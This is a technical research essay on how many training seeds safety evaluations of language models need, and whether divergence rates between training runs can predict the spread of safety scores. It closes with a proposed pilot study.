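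Eight pretraining runs with four post-training seeds each give a margin of ±2.0 points and use about 7,000 GPU-hours. Twelve pretraining runs with one seed each give almost the same margin but use about 9,300. If σ has to be estimated from the same runs, the first design loses part of this advantage, because the margin then depends on a factor from Student's t-distribution that is larger for fewer pretraining runs (2.36 for eight, 2.20 for twelve).

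If suitable pretrained models already exist, as in a public suite, C_B is zero, and evaluators should post-train each model once before post-training any a second time.

Testing for a rare failure by post-training one pretrained model 59 times would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, compared with 46,000 for 59 complete runs. But if none of the 59 post-trained models showed the failure, that would exclude a 5% failure rate only among models post-trained from that one starting point. A failure that arises in pretraining could affect half of all pretraining runs and still be absent from this one.

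Pretraining compute rises steeply with model size. Chang and colleagues cite a study that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, using about 15,000 GPU-hours each on an older type of GPU. Developers of much larger models will usually have a single pretraining run, but they can still make a precise claim if they limit it to models post-trained from that run. With a σ_P of 2.1 points, five post-training runs would estimate the average for that pretrained model to within 2 points, or seven if σ_P has to be estimated from the same runs. At the one-billion-parameter scale, these runs would take 160 to 220 GPU-hours in total, less than a third of the compute for one pretraining run.

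## Can a divergence rate predict or reduce the number of seeds?

A divergence rate can set the number of seeds only by predicting σ², the variance in score between runs of the same training recipe. Whether it can predict σ² depends on whether the runs end close together, as far apart as unrelated runs, or in separate groups that behave differently.

### While the gap is small

Suppose many runs start about δ₀ apart, where δ₀ is tiny, and train with shared noise. As long as the gap between two runs stays small, the difference between their scores is roughly proportional to it. If k is the constant of proportionality and the gap grows like e^(λT) over T steps, then

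σ² ≈ k² · δ₀² · e^(2λT)

The number of seeds grows by the same factor, e^(2λT), so in principle it follows from λ.

The difficulty is that T is large. An error of ε in λ multiplies the predicted number of seeds by e^(2εT). Keeping that factor below 2 requires

ε < ln 2 / (2T)

The pretraining runs by Chang and colleagues lasted 69,369 steps, so the limit on the error in the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per step. Their average early rate of 0.09 per step would have to be accurate to about 0.006% and hold for the rest of training.

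Finite-time exponents can vary far more than that. In Ly and Gong's four-weight network, estimates of one exponent over T steps had a variance of 2D/T, with D about 0.18. Over 69,369 steps, the standard deviation would be 0.0023, about 450 times the permitted error, and reducing it to the permitted error would require averaging about 200,000 runs of that length. A language model would have a different D, but a single run would be enough only if D were about 200,000 times smaller.

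In other words, an evaluator must know the total growth over the whole run to within a factor of 1.4. Training slightly perturbed copies to the end would measure this growth directly, but the evaluator could then test the finished copies and use the spread of their scores instead of the exponent.

The formula also covers only a narrow range of rates. In the same-seed reruns, the relative distance was 2.5 parts in a million after the first step and could not rise much above 1.41, so it could grow at most about 560,000-fold. Exponential growth over the full run would exceed that limit unless λ were below 0.00019 per step. As λ goes from zero to 0.00019, the predicted number of seeds changes by a factor of about 300 billion.

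Even a perfectly known λ may give the wrong variance. *Predictability*, a review of how errors grow in physical systems, describes generalised Lyapunov exponents L(q), where L(q) is the growth rate of the average qth power of the gap. Variance depends on L(2), which equals 2λ only if growth rates do not fluctuate. In the earlier example, where the gap doubles or shrinks to a quarter with equal probability, the formula predicts that the variance halves at every step, but it roughly doubles.

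### After saturation

Once the distance between runs has saturated, λ no longer affects the variance. Two maps with the same exponent, the logistic map and the tent map, prove that λ can't determine it. The logistic map is x → 4x(1 − x). The tent map sends x to 2x if x is below ½ and to 2(1 − x) otherwise. Its slope is always 2 or −2, so its exponent is ln 2, the same as the logistic map's.

Their variances differ:

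- In the tent map, two points lead to each value y, namely y/2 and 1 − y/2. The map stretches the region around each of them to twice its length, which halves the density of points there. The two halves add up to the original density, so evenly spread points stay evenly spread. The variance of an even distribution between 0 and 1 is 1/12.
- In the logistic map, x = sin²φ = ½ − ½cos 2φ, where the angle φ is evenly spread. The square of the cosine averages ½, so the variance is ¼ · ½ = 1/8.

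Estimating the average of x with a standard error of 0.01 takes 1,250 unrelated trajectories of the logistic map and about 830 of the tent map. The difference is larger for rare events. A typical trajectory is above 0.99 for 6.4% of steps in the logistic map and 1% in the tent map. If a value above 0.99 counted as a safety failure, an experimenter would need 46 runs of the logistic map or 299 of the tent map for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

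The two maps are the same system in different coordinates. If y follows the tent map, then x = sin²(πy/2) follows the logistic map, because the next value of x is sin²(πy) = 4 sin²(πy/2) cos²(πy/2) = 4x(1 − x). As with the earlier change from x to the angle φ, the conversion rescales gaps by a factor that doesn't accumulate from step to step, so both maps have the same exponent. Their variances differ because the conversion moves the points themselves, crowding them towards 0 and 1.

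A safety test also turns a model's state, its billion weights, into a different quantity. A training recipe has the same exponent whichever test is used, but the variance depends on the test. For the models of Chang and colleagues, σ was 3.44 points on jailbreaks and 4.51 on harmless prompts, so a single rate could not have given both.

### When runs end in distinct groups

If a share p of runs scores a and the rest score b, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p)(a − b)². The growth rate of small gaps between runs does not determine p. In the earlier loss with valleys at −1 and +1, gaps near the ridge grow by 10% per step at a learning rate of 0.1. If the starting weights are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, half the runs end in each valley. If the mean is 0.2 instead, only 2.3% end at −1, and the variance is 11 times smaller even though the growth rate on the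 ridge is the same.

Researchers who study systems with several possible outcomes use a different measure, basin stability, which is the probability that a system ends in a particular state after a disturbance that may be large. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020), a study of climate tipping points, notes that Lyapunov exponents describe the response to small disturbances.

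*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) estimates this probability by counting. The method draws N random starting points, runs each one until its outcome is clear, and records the share S that reaches the state in question. The standard error of S is √(S(1 − S)/N), which doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. A network with a billion weights therefore needs no more runs than a network with one weight, although each run takes much more computing.

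Sampling can estimate how often each outcome occurs even when individual outcomes are unpredictable. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum whose basins have fractal boundaries. Changing the numerical precision changed the outcome from some starting points, but the estimated share of starting points leading to each outcome, based on a sample of 1,000, mostly stayed within one standard error. The estimates were less reliable for riddled basins, where lowering the precision changed the shares by up to 50% in one example.

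Rounding is part of neural network training, so the relevant probability is the one at the precision the developer uses. If basins are riddled, however, a pilot that saves compute by using a different number format might give the wrong probabilities. Schultz and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate at a lower precision and checking whether it changes by more than the sampling error.

### Where the proposal might still work

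Short fine-tuning runs may end before the distance between them saturates. When Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of twelve models with the same seeds, the average non-refusal rate shifted by at most 0.96 points, and typically by about 0.6. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points between repeated runs, compared with 2.1 points between post-training seeds. Rounding and a small change in software therefore caused about 4% as much variance as a new seed. The squared distance between repeated models was about 7% of that between models trained with different seeds. The two percentages are close enough to be consistent with score differences being proportional to distance, but twelve pairs are too few to establish this.

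Even then, the formula for σ² would need changing. Runs with different data orders start from identical weights, and each new batch pushes them apart. If each push adds a variance of s² to the gap and then grows or shrinks at the rate λ, the variance of the gap after T steps is

s² · (1 + e^(2λ) + e^(4λ) + … + e^(2λ(T−1)))

When λ = 0, this equals s²T, so runs can differ substantially without exponential growth. A prediction therefore requires both λ and the strength of the batch noise.

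A developer can test whether fine-tuning is in this regime by nudging copies of a model by two different amounts. In this regime, a nudge ten times larger should produce a final gap ten times larger. The fine-tuned image classifiers of Kwok and colleagues would fail this test, since a nudge 1,000 times larger increased the final distance between copies by only 2.5%. Language models would also have to pass the test when the gap is measured in the safety score.

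**Finite-size exponents.** The finite-size exponent λ(δ) still applies when the starting error is too large for the ordinary exponent to matter. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* examines this case. λ(δ) can also be used when each run has independent noise. Valadão and colleagues started pairs of turbulence simulations from identical states and gave each simulation its own random noise. For the smallest gaps, λ(δ) was very high because new noise dominated. For larger gaps, it fell to the ordinary exponent and then followed the same curve as in simulations without noise. Two fine-tuning runs that start from one checkpoint and use different data orders are in a similar situation, so this curve might separate the effects of batch noise and amplification.

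Because λ(δ) depends on how distance is measured, evaluators could define the gap as the difference between two models' answers to safety prompts. The gap at which λ(δ) falls to zero would then be how different their answers eventually become. But finding it requires training until the gaps stop growing, which removes most of the benefit of using short runs. Training also changes over time, so a gap of the same size may grow quickly at step 100 and hardly at all at step 50,000. The method would be useful if curves fitted to short runs of some recipes correctly predicted the final gaps of other recipes.

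**Unstable directions.** The number of positive exponents sets the minimum ensemble size in data assimilation, but a recipe with more of them does not necessarily produce models whose scores vary more. For example, m independent logistic maps have m positive exponents. A score that uses only the first map has a variance of 1/8, whatever the value of m. The average of all m maps has a variance of 1/(8m), which falls as m grows, and their sum has a variance of m/8, which rises.

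The count might be a better guide to how many different patterns of failure a recipe can produce. To test this, researchers would need to compare the count with the number of independent patterns in per-prompt failure rates, across many recipes. Kwok and colleagues give mixed evidence on a related question. In small image classifiers, combining the predictions of two networks helped more when their internal representations were more dissimilar, but this did not hold for vision transformers fine-tuned on a 100-class task.

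### What divergence measurements can show

Measuring divergence can still help in planning an evaluation, for example by showing whether two runs are effectively independent. Experimenters often compare two methods using the same random choices, hoping that luck affects both equally and cancels in the difference. Giving two recipes the same seed can't be expected to achieve this in pretraining, because rounding alone makes same-seed reruns almost as different as runs with different seeds. In post-training, repeated runs stay so close together that sharing a seed may help if the change of recipe disturbs training only slightly.

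Divergence measurements can also show which stages of training evaluators have to repeat. If copies that separate in one stage still give the same safety results after all later stages, evaluators can run that stage once. They have to compare the copies after the last stage because models that look alike partway through training can separate later.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, showed this with copies of a one-billion-parameter model. They started from a checkpoint that had seen about 49 billion tokens and trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each, with a different kind of text for each copy. All six then received the same post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, they were within about one percentage point of one another on refusal, ability and instruction following. Preference tuning then reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2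 points in the copy that had last seen web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had last seen safety-related text. A similar difference appeared when reinforcement learning on a mathematical task replaced preference tuning.

The result shows that similar scores after one stage are weak evidence that the models will respond alike to the next. These copies differed in their data, not their seeds, so the result doesn't show how often seeds have delayed effects.

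### Branching from a shared start

Evaluators could save compute by pretraining one model part of the way, copying it, and finishing each copy with a different data order. If n runs share a fraction f of their training, this saves f(n − 1)/n of the compute needed for n separate runs.

By step 2,500, or 3.6% of pretraining, the distance between same-seed reruns had reached 86% of the distance between runs with different seeds. If the differences that matter for safety arise that early, copies of a shared run have to separate before then. With 12 runs, sharing the first 2,500 steps would save at most 3.3% of the pretraining compute, or about 300 of 8,900 GPU-hours.

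Branching later saves more compute but can understate the variance. Branches from a single start show how much scores vary among those branches, but not how much the average score varies from one start to another. The variance splits the same way for runs that share noise, and *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) also applies this split to repeated training runs.

In the Pólya urn, sharing the first 10 of 1,000 draws and then letting the copies continue independently saves less than 1% of the work, but the copies show only about 17% of the true variance. An evaluator who used that smaller variance to choose the number of seeds would train about a sixth as many as necessary.

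The map x → 0.9x + ξ behaves in the opposite way. Copies that separate only 50 steps before the end still show 99.997% of the variance, so they can share nearly the whole run with almost no loss of variance.

Image classifiers seem closer to the urn, since copies that separated after the first few epochs ended in the same basin in the earlier experiments by Frankle and Fort. The question is open for the safety scores of language models, and distance between weights can't settle it. A direct test would branch runs at, say, 0%, 4%, 20% and 50% of pretraining, finish them with independent data orders, and compare the spread of their safety scores after post-training. If the branches from 50% showed nearly the full variance, 12 runs branched there would use 6.5 times the compute of one full run, 46% less than 12 separate runs. Evaluators would have to repeat the test with several starts, because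 one start might produce unusually similar or varied branches.

### The closest existing attempts

No published study appears to have derived a number of seeds from a measured divergence rate. The closest work uses other measurements from training. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, tested whether early results could reduce the number of runs needed to compare two models. He trained three kinds of image classifier on three datasets, with 50 runs for each combination.

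The method subtracts the part of each run's final accuracy that its early validation loss explains:

adjusted accuracy = final accuracy − θ · (early loss − average early loss)

Here early loss is the loss on held-out images about a third of the way through training, and θ is a coefficient that the method estimates separately for each model. If early loss and final accuracy have correlation r, the best choice of θ lowers the variance by a fraction r².

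With 50 runs per model, the adjustment narrowed the confidence interval in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%, and widened it slightly in the ninth. With an 8.8% reduction, evaluators could get the original interval width from about 17% fewer runs. With ten runs per model, the adjustment widened all nine intervals, by up to 12.4%, because ten runs were too few to estimate θ well. Searching hundreds of logged quantities for the one with the highest correlation often made the results worse. The same problem would arise with a divergence rate if evaluators estimated its relationship to the final score from only a few runs.

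Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a way to estimate which benchmarks' scores vary most between runs using less compute. They trained ten one-billion-parameter language models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. They compared the variation between these runs with the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run. The variation among checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in how much scores varied with initial weights, and 86% of the differences in how much they varied with data order.

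This measure requires no extra training, so a divergence rate would have to outperform it to be worth using. But the benchmarks tested knowledge, mathematics and coding rather than safety. The result also compares tests rather than recipes, so it doesn't show that the measure can identify which recipes have a large σ. Part of the agreement may arise because short tests are noisier in both comparisons.

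### A pilot study

Under the proposal, recipes whose runs diverge faster have more variable safety scores. Testing this requires many recipes, because each recipe supplies only one rate and one variance. Starting with post-training would take the least compute, but gaps between runs are also most likely to stay small at that stage.

A pilot could use 20 post-training recipes applied to the same one-billion-parameter base model:

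1. For each recipe, choose five seeds. With each seed, train an unchanged copy and two copies nudged by amounts that differ tenfold, using shared noise and deterministic arithmetic, for the first 5% of the steps.
2. Measure the gaps in weights and in answers to safety prompts. Fit a growth rate, and check whether the gaps are proportional to the nudges.
3. Train five full runs of each recipe with different seeds, score them on the same safety test, and calculate the variance after subtracting sampling noise.
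4. Use ten recipes to fit the relationship between the rate and the variance, then predict the variance of the other ten.

Based on the compute figures that Chang and colleagues report, the full runs would take about 3,200 GPU-hours and the short ones about 450, or roughly as much as five pretraining runs. Jiménez-González and colleagues found a different exponent for each starting point, so the short runs need several seeds. Danovski and colleagues treat the average exponent as a valid summary only if the exponents cluster around a single peak, so the pilot should report the whole distribution of exponents.

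The recipes must differ widely in σ, because a variance estimated from five runs is typically wrong by a factor of about two. On a logarithmic scale, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.87 with the estimated variances if σ typically varies by a factor of two between recipes, but only about 0.41 if σ typically varies by 20%. With 20 recipes, a correlation must reach 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, so in the second case the pilot could easily miss a perfect predictor. A few recipes should also have 20 full runs each, to check whether the predicted number of seeds is right to within a factor of two.

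The learning rate can change both the divergence rate and the variance, so some recipes should share a learning rate and differ in their data or batch size. The experiment should also test whether the divergence rate predicts σ better than simpler measures do, including the learning rate alone, the average σ of the other recipes, and the variation among late checkpoints. Jordan's formula, which uses only the error rate and the number of test questions, would show how much of the spread is test-set noise.

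A pretraining version of this test could reuse existing models. Chang and colleagues have released judge labels for models from 25 recipes with three pretraining seeds each, so the variances are already available. Four short runs of 2,500 steps for each recipe would take about 2,700 GPU-hours in total, less than four full pretraining runs would take. But with only three seeds, each estimate of σ is uncertain by about half, so this version could detect only a strong relationship between divergence rate and variance. If divergence rates clearly failed to predict the variances of the post-training recipes, that would be a good reason not to run the pretraining version.
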